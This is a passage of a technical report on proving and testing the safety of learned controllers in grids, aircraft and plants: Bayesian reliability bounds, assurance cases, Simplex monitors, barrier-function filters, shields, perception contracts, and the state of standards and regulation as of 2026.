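All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who isn't quite sure of that. They use a model in which one result can affect the next, and find the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

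If the assessor gives any probability to the tests being positively correlated, but none to the system being completely faultless, this lowest confidence first rises with the number of successful tests, then falls towards zero. In the examples, the assessor was only 5 percent sure of the positive correlation.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an assessor considers three explanations for a series of successes:

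- with probability 75 percent, the system is good, with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and independent tests
- with probability 20 percent, it is slightly too unreliable, with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and independent tests
- with probability 5 percent, it has the same excessive pfd, but the tests are so strongly correlated that either all of them succeed or all of them fail

The last column of the table shows what happens if the good system is faultless instead.

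| Successes in a row | Confidence in a good system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ | Confidence in a faultless system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 86% |
| 40,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | Below 1% | 94% |

Early test successes are evidence against the possibility that the system is unreliable and the tests are independent. But even a good system, with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵, should fail about ten times in a million demands. If it never fails, the assessor has to consider that the tests may be unable to reveal a failure, perhaps because the test demands are all easy or the program that marks the answers is broken.

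In *Demonstrating Software Reliability*, Salako and Zhao show that confidence doesn't fall if the system might be faultless, but it levels off below certainty, at about θ/(θ + φ), where φ is the prior probability that tests are positively correlated. For the assessor with θ = 0.9, a φ of 1 percent limits confidence to 98.9 percent. No number of demands can then give 99 percent confidence, although 24,000 had seemed enough.

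A few failures can sometimes help, because they show that the tests aren't all bound to succeed. If the system then succeeds often enough, confidence can approach certainty, although this takes many more tests. This approach would suit a self-driving car, which nobody expects to be perfect, but a reactor protection system that failed a test would go back for repair.

Assessors can lower φ by checking the tests. For instance, they could plant known faults in a copy of the controller and confirm that the test program reports them. A day spent on this could strengthen the reliability claim more than another 100,000 successful tests would.

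### Holding the evidence together

The claim depends on a proof, a test record, the quality of the tests and a judgement about common causes. An assurance case is a structured argument that shows how these together support the claim. It is usually a tree with the main claim at the top. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is simple enough for evidence to support directly.

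For a two-channel system, the main claim might be that the pfd is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. The claims supporting it would cover the pfd of A, the pnp of B and the value of C. The formula is valid only if either channel alone is enough, so that would be a further claim.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) examine the part of such a case that concerns random tests. To trust the tests, a reviewer must accept that the program that checks the test results is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the team tested the same software it will install. These three points only suggest the conclusion, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a "side claim" that nothing else could invalidate the tests, which makes the conclusion follow logically. They want every step to follow logically wherever possible, because any remaining doubt then has to appear as a claim that someone can challenge.

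Such a challenge is called a "defeater". In the example, the developers support the marking program by showing that it worked well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. A marking program that gets the new requirements wrong would have done just as well on the old version, so this evidence doesn't show whether the program is sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby measure how strongly evidence supports a claim by taking the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, subtracting the probability of seeing it if the claim is false, and dividing the result by the sum of the two. If developers would see a good result 90 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, the score is zero. If they would see it 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false, the score is 0.8. In most cases, though,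 Bloomfield and Rushby advise against using numbers here and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high.

An assurance case can also expose a threat that falls between safety and security work. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), which proposes how to translate "safety" and "security" into Chinese, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developers claim to have dealt with every identified hazard. An attacker who gets past the signature check on a software update could change how the car perceives its surroundings. Security staff may be responsible for such an attack, but it would defeat the developers' safety claim.

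Zhao also summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's later work on AI. They advise against relying mainly on a machine-learning component that is hard to explain. Developers of high-risk systems should reduce their reliance on it through layered defences, diversity, runtime monitors, external guards and simpler parts that are easier to justify. The assurance case should then address whether the AI is used safely in a particular system, not whether it is safe in the abstract.

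Salako and Zhao say that self-driving car software can't be expected to be fault-free, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. In the two-channel bound, a large network therefore usually belongs in channel A, where tests support a modest pfd, and something simpler has to provide the small pnp. A network as small as the battery's could be an exception, since a verifier can check all of it.

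### Are the numbers more than guesses?

Critics can object that a pnp of 1 in 100 or a θ of 0.9 is an opinion that a formula makes look precise. No test on a single program can measure its pnp, because the program is either perfect or not. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues interpret the number by treating the program as a random draw from an imaginary urn of every program a similar team could have written for the same task, but nobody can inspect that urn. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience in assessing a pnp, and Salako and Zhao call obtaining sound prior beliefs from experts an open problem.

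Defenders reply that the usual alternative depends on the same judgement but leaves it unstated, while an explicit pnp gives critics a number to dispute. Rushby's example is DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software. It listed 57 objectives for software whose failure would be "major", 65 if it would be "hazardous" and 66 if it would be "catastrophic". He puts the corresponding failure rates at about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. He asks how eight more objectives could make software a hundred times as reliable, and how one stricter test requirement could then do so again.

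Conservative Bayesian inference also requires few opinions from an assessor, who can vary them to see how much they matter. Some changes matter little, such as moving θ from 50 to 90 percent, which only halves the number of tests. But when θ is 90 percent, raising φ from 0.5 to 1 percent makes 99 percent confidence impossible to reach, and few people could say which of those two values of φ is right.

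The reply is more convincing for modest claims, because someone could in principle check them against experience. If 300 comparable verified components had served for decades without revealing a fault, that would support a pnp of about 1 in 100 at 95 percent confidence, although some faults might still be hidden. Supporting a pnp of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 components. Littlewood and Rushby cite the good record of highly assured aircraft software as support for very small values, but that software went through years of review and was not learned from data.

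## Can a small verified component keep a learned controller safe?

In the earlier example with two batteries, a proven controller couldn't make up for a faulty network because both acted on the grid at once. Engineers can avoid this problem by placing a small proven component between the network and its battery. Every command must then pass through that component, so the safety proof no longer depends on what the network does.

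At each step, the learned controller reads the state of the plant and proposes an action. A runtime monitor predicts where that action could lead. If every possible result is acceptable, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, either a safety filter alters the action or a simple backup controller takes over.

### Switching to a backup

The best-known design with a backup is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software safely during operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers don't need the same abilities. For example,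 a self-driving car's backup might only be able to brake.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall ten metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the plant in recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup can maintain safety indefinitely. It must switch to the backup if the proposed action could cause a violation before the next decision or leave the plant in an unrecoverable state at that point.

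Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built such a monitor for a microgrid, a local grid that can run separately from the main one. A neural network controlled a solar plant's inverter, whose voltage had to stay within 3 percent of its target. The backup was a conventional controller that they proved safe with a barrier certificate. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the certificate's value one step ahead and subtracted the largest possible prediction error. If the result was no longer positive, it switched to the backup.

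They tested the design on an industry-standard real-time simulator, with 100 ordinary runs in each of three grid configurations. The monitor never intervened in these runs. The network brought the voltage to its target in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 to 116 for the backup. They then searched 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's inputs that would make it fail, and found 19 across the three configurations. All 19 led to a voltage violation without the monitor, and none did with it. The backup returned control to the network within about 0.06 seconds on average.

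In another test, a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage replaced the network. The monitor switched away from it after 127 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have exceeded its limit. The monitor therefore prevented the violation while leaving the dummy controller in charge for nearly as long as possible.

When the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at almost the last moment. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as runtime assurance with a human pilot as the unverified controller. The US Air Force has credited the system with saving at least ten pilots since 2014. This is good evidence that a late automatic takeover can work on a real machine, although the system contains no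 machine learning.

In 2018, Google and DeepMind described a learned controller that ran the cooling of several data centres, proposing new settings every five minutes. The local control system checked these settings against its own limits before applying them. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30 percent but didn't say how often the checks rejected a proposal.

### A filter for the battery

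A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only as much of a command as necessary. In the battery example, a disturbance can add up to 0.1 to the deviation, so the next deviation stays within 0.5 if

|0.9x + u| ≤ 0.4.

Suppose the deviation is 0.4 and the network proposes a correction of +0.2. The left side would be 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.56, so the filter cuts the correction to +0.04. It also cuts the faulty network's +0.3 at a deviation of 0.37 to +0.067. The filter never changes the original network's output, because 0.9x − 0.5x is never larger than 0.2 in size.

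A verifier needs to check only this inequality, so the proof would be no harder if the network had a billion weights. But the proof assumes that the battery can carry out the command. At a deviation of 0.5, the term 0.9x is 0.45, so the battery must be able to deliver a correction of −0.05. To withstand disturbances of 0.3, it must be able to deliver −0.25, five times as much.

| Largest disturbance | Filter's limit | Correction needed at a deviation of 0.5 |
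|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | None | No correction is enough |

Software cannot supply this reserve, so the owner has to buy a large enough power converter and keep enough charge in the battery, much as grid operators pay for spinning reserve. The proof is possible only because of this physical margin, and the engineer can use the calculation behind the proof to work out how much reserve to buy.

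Measurement errors also reduce the margin. If the reading of x can be wrong by 0.02, the term 0.9x can be wrong by 0.018, so the filter's limit falls from 0.4 to 0.382. At a reading of 0.5, the filter requires a correction of −0.068 instead of −0.05.

### Control barrier functions

On a larger plant, engineers often derive the filter's inequality from a control barrier function. The barrier certificates described earlier apply to a plant with one particular controller, whereas a control barrier function requires only that every safe state have at least one available action that keeps the plant safe.

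Engineers often write it as a function h that is zero or positive in safe states, such as h = 0.25 − x² for the battery. In continuous time, a common form of the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, h is zero and may not fall any further. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise (u − u_proposed)², subject to the barrier condition and the actuator's limits.

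Sometimes no action satisfies both constraints. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) therefore lets the filter violate the barrier condition by an amount called slack, with a penalty of κ times the slack squared. This can let the deviation slightly exceed its limit even when the battery has enough power to prevent it. For the proposal of +0.2 at a deviation of 0.4, a κ of 100 gives a command of about +0.0416, and the next deviation can reach 0.5016. A higher κ reduces the excess, and a slightly tighter limit can compensate for the rest.

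They tested their filter in simulations of two standard grids with conventional controllers, although the method also allows learned ones. The filter adjusted the targets sent to the generators' voltage and power controls. The deviations in the table are calculated from the barrier values they report, assuming a 60 Hz grid.

| Test | Limit | Largest deviation without filter | Largest deviation with filter |
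|---|---|---|---|
| Four generators, load rises 5 percent | Voltage within 5 percent | 9.5 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Four generators, one disconnects | Frequency within 0.5 Hz | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| Ten generators, load rises 15 percent | Voltage within 5 percent | 16 percent | 8 percent |
| Ten generators, load rises 20 percent | Voltage within 5 percent | Collapse after 2.6 seconds | 9 percent |

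The filter helped in all four tests but kept the grid within its limit in only one. In the other three, the generators' controls didn't have enough range for any filter to keep it there. Albustami and colleagues obtained formal certificates only for milder tests, in which the load rose by 2 percent and differed from the forecast by at most 1 percent.

Other teams have put filters around learned controllers for grids. Tabas and Zhang's *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) derives a formula that replaces the optimisation. On a nine-bus test grid, their learned frequency controller was more cost-effective than conventional robust controllers with the same safety guarantee. *SAVER* (2021) adjusts a network's reactive power commands so that voltages stay within limits.

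Similar filters can protect the converters that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. In *Constrained Grid-Forming Control for Photovoltaic Systems*, Afshari and Groß (2026) simulated a filter that keeps a solar plant's currents and voltages within limits during grid faults and sudden changes in sunlight. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) presents a current filter that works with almost any controller whose output has no sudden jumps. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how barrier functions have also been used on VISTA, an F-16 aircraft modified for research.

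### Shields that learn about the plant

Researchers who train controllers by trial and error often call the protective component a shield. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate it with a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. The train travels at speed v, accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate B, and chooses between them every T seconds. The shield allows it to accelerate only if it could do so for a whole interval and still stop in time:

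vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ distance left.

At 20 metres per second, with A and B both 1 metre per second squared and T equal to one second, the train travels 20.5 metres while accelerating and then needs 220.5 metres to stop. The shield therefore makes it brake once fewer than 241 metres are left.

Brakes slow a train less on a downhill slope. A fixed shield has to assume the steepest possible slope everywhere, so the train often brakes much too early. Feng and colleagues' adaptive shield estimates the slope from measurements and lets the train brake later where those measurements support it. Because measurements are noisy, each estimate has a small chance of being wrong. The shield keeps the total chance of error within a fixed limit, such as one in ten million per run. The proof holds for every slope in the current estimated range, so nobody has to redo it when the estimate changes.

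The table shows average results from four of their simulated tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Score with no shield | Score with fixed shield | Score with adaptive shield | Training crashes with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
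| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither type of shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield recovered about half of the performance lost with the fixed one on the hill, and most or all of it in the other tasks. But the simulations satisfied the assumptions in the proofs, so the lack of crashes is weak evidence of safety in a plant that violates them.

Other adaptive shields learn more of the model from data and give weaker guarantees. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one such shield allowed about as many violations as an ideal shield in most test environments. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports consistently fewer violations than other methods when the plant's behaviour changed in hidden ways, but only in simulation.

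### When a network also reads the sensors

A filter needs to know the state of the plant. Frequency meters have a stated accuracy, but a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images usually doesn't. A perception contract provides the missing specification. For every true state, it defines a set of readings that the network may return. It has to meet two conditions:

- under the stated conditions, the network's reading always falls within the set
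- the plant stays safe whichever reading in the set the controller receives

The battery's perception contract is "within 0.02 of the true deviation", and the filter's limit of 0.382 satisfies the second condition. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the idea to driving with a speedometer that may be wrong by 5 miles an hour. The driver can still avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 miles an hour below the speed limit.

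Engineers can prove the second condition, but for a large vision network they usually have to test the first. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard formula for the number of tests. Estimating what share of readings conform to the contract, to within one percentage point at 99 percent confidence, would take about 23,000 images with known positions. If 99 percent of readings conform, the proof of safety doesn't cover the other 1 percent.

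They applied the method to a camera-based system that guides an aircraft over the last 2,300 metres to the runway. Their program narrows the range of lighting and other conditions until it can prove a safe landing or finds a case that fails. It found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. Even without a complete guarantee, an operator can use this result to rule out camera-guided landings when the sun is low. In early 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the approach for landing drones on an aircraft carrier. Boeing planned to try it on an experimental aircraft later that year.

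Later work deals with errors that vary by situation. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) sets a separate error limit for each region of states, so a large error in one region doesn't widen the limits in the others. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract to work back from a reading to the states that could have produced it.

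*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines perception with a shield for an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The system calculates a set of possible positions and allows an action only if it is acceptable for all of them. The user chooses the probability that the set includes the true position, but this probability applies to each observation. At 99 percent and one observation a second, the set could miss the true position 36 times an hour.

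### Wrong models and late alarms

A filter lets the learned controller take the plant up to the limit, so even a small error in the model can matter. Suppose the network is faulty and the filter sets the correction to −0.05 at a deviation of 0.5. If the battery delivers only 90 percent of that correction, the next deviation can reach 0.505. The simplest repair is to design the filter for larger disturbances than engineers expect, which requires more reserve.

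Engineers can also measure the model's error. Damare and colleagues compared the model behind their certificate with a more detailed simulator. In the configuration where they measured how early the monitor switches, the model's voltage differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08 percent. The monitor switched on average 0.46 percent below the voltage limit, a large enough margin to cover the difference. But their proof doesn't account for this error, and they leave noise and other uncertainty to future work.

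A mechanism missing from a model is harder to allow for than an inaccurate number. Albustami and colleagues' model omits protection relays, so a filter based on it could have missed the mechanism that spread the Iberian blackout. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing shields treat their description of the environment as fixed and correct. It proposes revising the shield's specification during operation when conditions change. That can help once the monitor has measurements of the new behaviour, but the Iberian cascade on 28 April 2025 took less than half a minute.

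The monitor also has to act early enough. If each correction takes effect a second late, the battery's filter must predict the next deviation and apply its limit to that prediction. The prediction can be wrong by 0.1, so the limit falls from 0.4 to 0.31. The battery still needs a reserve of only 0.05, but if no correction is already under way, the deviation must start below about 0.44 instead of 0.5.

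Slow computation can cause such delays. Albustami and colleagues' filter had 20 milliseconds for each step. In the hardest test, it took 15 milliseconds on average but up to 87, with nearly all of that time spent preparing the optimisation problem. They suggest using faster software or holding the previous command until the next one is ready. If the filter holds a command, its safety condition must also cover the longer interval.

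### A backup that cannot recover

A backup may be safe in general but unable to help in the current state, for example because the network has used almost all of the battery's charge. The monitor should therefore track the charge as well as the frequency, and switch to the backup while the battery still has enough charge for it to work.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the backup controller during operation when engineers can't prove it safe in advance. Before accepting an action, the monitor predicts what the backup would do next. If that plan is safe, the monitor stores it and allows the action; otherwise, the plant follows the last safe plan, an option that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes. The backup can then be a neural network. In simulations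 of groups of F-16s, this design prevented collisions even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

### Filters in conflict and needless trips

Filters can fail together, as the four separately proven batteries did. If two batteries share a grid that currently has no deviation, each filter allows a correction of up to +0.4, so the next deviation can reach 0.8 before any disturbance. Dividing the allowance in advance again fixes this. If each filter requires |0.45x + u| ≤ 0.2 for its own battery, the two corrections together always satisfy the original condition. *Decentralized Safety-Critical Control of Resilient DC Microgrids with Large-Signal Stability Guarantees* (2025) develops a more general approach for small direct-current grids, with separate voltage limits for the converters and a stability guarantee for the whole grid.

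Limits on different quantities can also conflict, as when Spanish operators' efforts to damp the oscillations raised the voltage. A single filter can account for these limits together. In the first test in the grid results table, Albustami and colleagues' filter kept four voltages and four frequencies within their limits simultaneously. When the limits can't all hold, the penalties on slack determine which one the filter breaks, so engineers should set these penalties according to the damage each breach would do.

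A filter or monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong, and the earlier reliability calculations showed that such false alarms can cancel much of its benefit. Some unnecessary intervention comes from a backup that stays in control too long. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional Simplex design never returns control to the advanced controller. The paper's version does, and it also retrains that controller's neural network after a mistake.

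Returning control to the learned controller too soon can make the two controllers alternate rapidly. To prevent this, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a switching rule that returns control only when the system is both safe and stable. Damare and colleagues return control only when the plant is likely to stay safe for several more steps. In one configuration, raising the required number of steps from two to four increased the backup's average time in control from 7 steps to 16, which also gave the network more time to retrain. After retraining with the two-step rule, some of the misleading inputs still caused violations, but none did with the three- and four-step rules.

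Engineers can also design a filter to stay inactive during normal operation. *Safety Filter for Limiting the Current of Grid-Forming Matrix Modular Multilevel Converters* (2025) defines a region of normal states in which the converter's filter does not act. For aircraft, *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) makes avoiding needless activations an explicit aim. Pilots who fly low on purpose might switch off a system that activates needlessly.

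### Plants that cannot simply stop

A grid has no safe state equivalent to stopping a train or shutting down a reactor. Even switching off the battery is unsafe, because if a disturbance of 0.1 persists, the deviation rises towards 1.0, twice the limit. In the Iberian blackout, each protective disconnection of a plant made the grid less safe.

The backup for such a plant has to keep it running, usually with lower performance. Damare and colleagues' backup kept controlling the voltage, but more slowly than the network. A backup also needs a reserve that the learned controller can't use. For example, if operators need 15 minutes to start another power station, the monitor has to take over while the battery can still hold the frequency for that long.

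## What do regulators and infrastructure operators accept today?

A company that wants a learned controller to run part of a grid or a chemical plant will find few finished rules about the evidence it needs, because most documents on machine learning in safety functions are still drafts. Under both the drafts and the older rules, the company has the best chance of approval if conventional equipment can keep the system safe whatever the controller does. None of the main documents requires a formal proof about the neural network.

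### Industrial safety functions

The current edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, dates from 2010. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard's software part marks AI as "not recommended" above integrity level 1, the least demanding of the four, and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. A developer can still use AI at the higher levels by justifying the choice to the safety assessor. The entry is about AI that corrects faults during operation, so it applies only loosely to a learned controller.

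ISO and IEC published more detailed guidance, TR 5469, in 2024. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The guidance sorts AI by its role in the plant (the usage level) and by how well engineers can assess it (the technology class). The battery examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Battery example |
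|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make the safety function's decisions | The network alone keeps the frequency within its limit |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but doesn't decide | A network checks the frequency sensor for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | AI writes part of the safety filter's code |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The network proposes commands and a filter corrects them |
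| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A network on a separate computer advises the operators |

Engineers can assess class I technology with existing standards, but class II needs additional methods. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III, so the guidance allows it only at level D.

Deep neural networks usually belong in class II or III. But if engineers can analyse and verify the learned values, they can treat the trained network as class I. The battery's two neurons should qualify because together they compute −0.5x, but a network with a million weights probably wouldn't.

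Level C matters because a network outside the safety function can still make that function act more often. Suppose the battery's filter fails to block 1 in 10,000 dangerous commands. If the network sends one dangerous command a year, the filter lets one through about once in 10,000 years. If a fault makes the network send one every second, the filter lets one through after about three hours on average.

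A large class III network behind a proven filter could therefore be hard to approve, even though the filter's proof holds for every command. The developer would have to persuade an assessor that the filter controls the network well enough for level D. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning during operation, so a design that does this would have to meet the same condition.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a design at level D. A learned model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation better. A separate emergency shutdown system, built with conventional safety logic, protects the plant.

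For class II, developers set acceptance criteria for data collection, training, and operation. For the battery, they might require records of several heatwaves, a proven limit on the network's slope, and a check of rounding errors on the installed processor. They then argue, perhaps in an assurance case, that the remaining risk meets a general criterion such as "as low as reasonably practicable".

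The third edition of IEC 61508 would turn some of this guidance into requirements. The draft of its first part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to class I, and to class II if developers also meet a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to a note in the draft, integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore advertise a level 3 processor running a network that has no integrity level.

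The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. The companion specification is also unfinished. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its first part will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps design safety functions. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*).

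A finished specification may not settle what counts as good evidence. Ladkin's comment on TR 5469, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning components in safety-critical applications.

### Aviation, nuclear power and the EU AI Act

Aircraft software developers normally trace every line of code back to a requirement. They can't do this for the weights of a neural network, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) list this as a gap in current certification. The two standards bodies' joint committee has worked on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025 it hoped to publish its development guidelines, ED-324, in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

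The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the rules cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) still labelled the supporting guidance a "Proposed Issue".

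In its guidance, EASA asks developers to define the operating domain, show that the training data represent it, and test the network on data not used in training. The existing limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure still applies. Tests of the network can't establish a failure rate that low, so other parts of the aircraft have to provide most of the protection.

Nuclear regulators have so far issued principles for AI instead of detailed rules. In 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper that builds on existing nuclear safety practice. They recommend closer scrutiny as the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy increase. In Britain, the plant's owner must also present a safety case. For computer-based protection systems, assessors expect evidence of good development as well as independent checks,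 which can include mathematical analysis of the code and statistical tests. This approach does not forbid learned components, but a large neural network would have trouble passing the code analysis.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. The duties for high-risk systems like these were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI in regulated products such as machinery and lifts, they begin on 2 August 2028.

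Under the Act, the supplier must reduce risks to an acceptable level, test the system's accuracy and robustness, document the system and make human oversight possible. Suppliers of infrastructure systems generally assess their own compliance. Operators must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure probability.

The battery's controller might not count as a safety component under the Act. The general definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, but the Act's preamble describes infrastructure safety components as ones that protect the system without being necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A learned monitor fits that description better than a learned controller that runs the battery every second.

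| Rules | Status in October 2026 | Main evidence | Learned component in a safety function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current, third edition expected | Failure probabilities for hardware, prescribed methods for software | Discouraged above level 1 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | Acceptance criteria and an overall safety argument | Classes I and II |
| EASA's AI rules | Proposed | Evidence about data, training and tests, plus existing numerical targets | Possible at Levels 1 and 2 |
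| Nuclear regulation | General rules in force, AI principles published | Safety case, code analysis and tests | Case by case |
| EU AI Act | In force, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Risk management, tests and documentation | Yes, as a high-risk system |

### Advice and control on power grids

The learned systems that grid operators describe in public mostly forecast or advise. Great Britain's system operator, for example, uses learned forecasts of solar output in its control room, where people decide how much reserve to hold. Some battery owners let software with learned price forecasts decide when to charge and discharge. This is closed-loop control, but a fixed rule in the power converter usually handles sudden changes in frequency. There seems to be no public register of learned controllers that act directly on a grid.

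Grid connection rules mostly concern how a plant behaves at the point where it joins the grid, however its owner programmed it. A learned controller can therefore pass the same connection tests as a conventional one. But a test with only a few frequency steps would almost certainly miss a fault like the one at 0.37 Hz.

A working group of equipment suppliers and other specialists at the International Society of Automation has proposed stricter limits in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), though the paper is not the society's official position. The group would not let generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, control high-consequence systems autonomously. A person would act as "command broker" and make the final decision. For power grids, the group would restrict any AI that affects the balance of supply and demand or reliability coordination, and assess other uses individually.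 For nuclear plants, it would also restrict AI in "safety-related" applications.

The group bases its boundary on determinism. It considers machine learning more acceptable than generative AI because machine learning can give the same output every time for the same input, whereas generative AI may not. Determinism helps engineers investigate a fault, but it doesn't make the controller safe, since the battery's faulty network is also deterministic.

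A human command broker can work for decisions that take minutes, such as whether to start a power station, but nobody could approve corrections that a battery makes every second. The working group also describes a solution from the nuclear industry that suits fast systems better. Nuclear engineers who replaced analogue circuits in the 1990s found the new software too large for formal methods. For some of the most critical systems, engineers later wrapped complex devices in a simple logic device, much like the battery's safety filter, that they could test completely.

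EPRI, a research institute that works closely with American power companies, launched SAFERai.power in 2026 to help utilities judge whether an AI system is ready for operational use. T&D World, a trade magazine, describes three planned products:

- a risk framework that covers failure modes, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use
- evidence packages, which are templates for suppliers and utilities to document the risks of a system
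- an open-source toolkit for assessments that vary with the tier

The tiers could allow a lighter assessment for a program that summarises maintenance reports than for one that sends commands to a battery. Having both sides document risks also makes sense, because the supplier knows the training data and the utility knows the plant. More than 25 organisations have joined, including the grid operators PJM and MISO and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards. Their participation doesn't make the framework compulsory, and the announcement includes no maximum failure rate or requirement for proof.

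The US National Academies have scheduled a workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 October 2026. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), Saman Zonouz, a member of the workshop's planning committee, describes the goal as a grid that keeps operating safely even if its AI fails or comes under attack, rather than an AI system that can never fail.

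### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out in 2024 to provide the proofs that current rules don't require. Dalrymple, who directed it until early 2026, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build support for "gatekeepers", systems that verify an AI's output before anyone relies on it. The possible applications in the archived calls in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* include energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

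The plan had three parts. One group of teams would build mathematical tools, another would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use them, and a third would apply the results to real problems. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the second part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools and widened their purpose beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and other fields.

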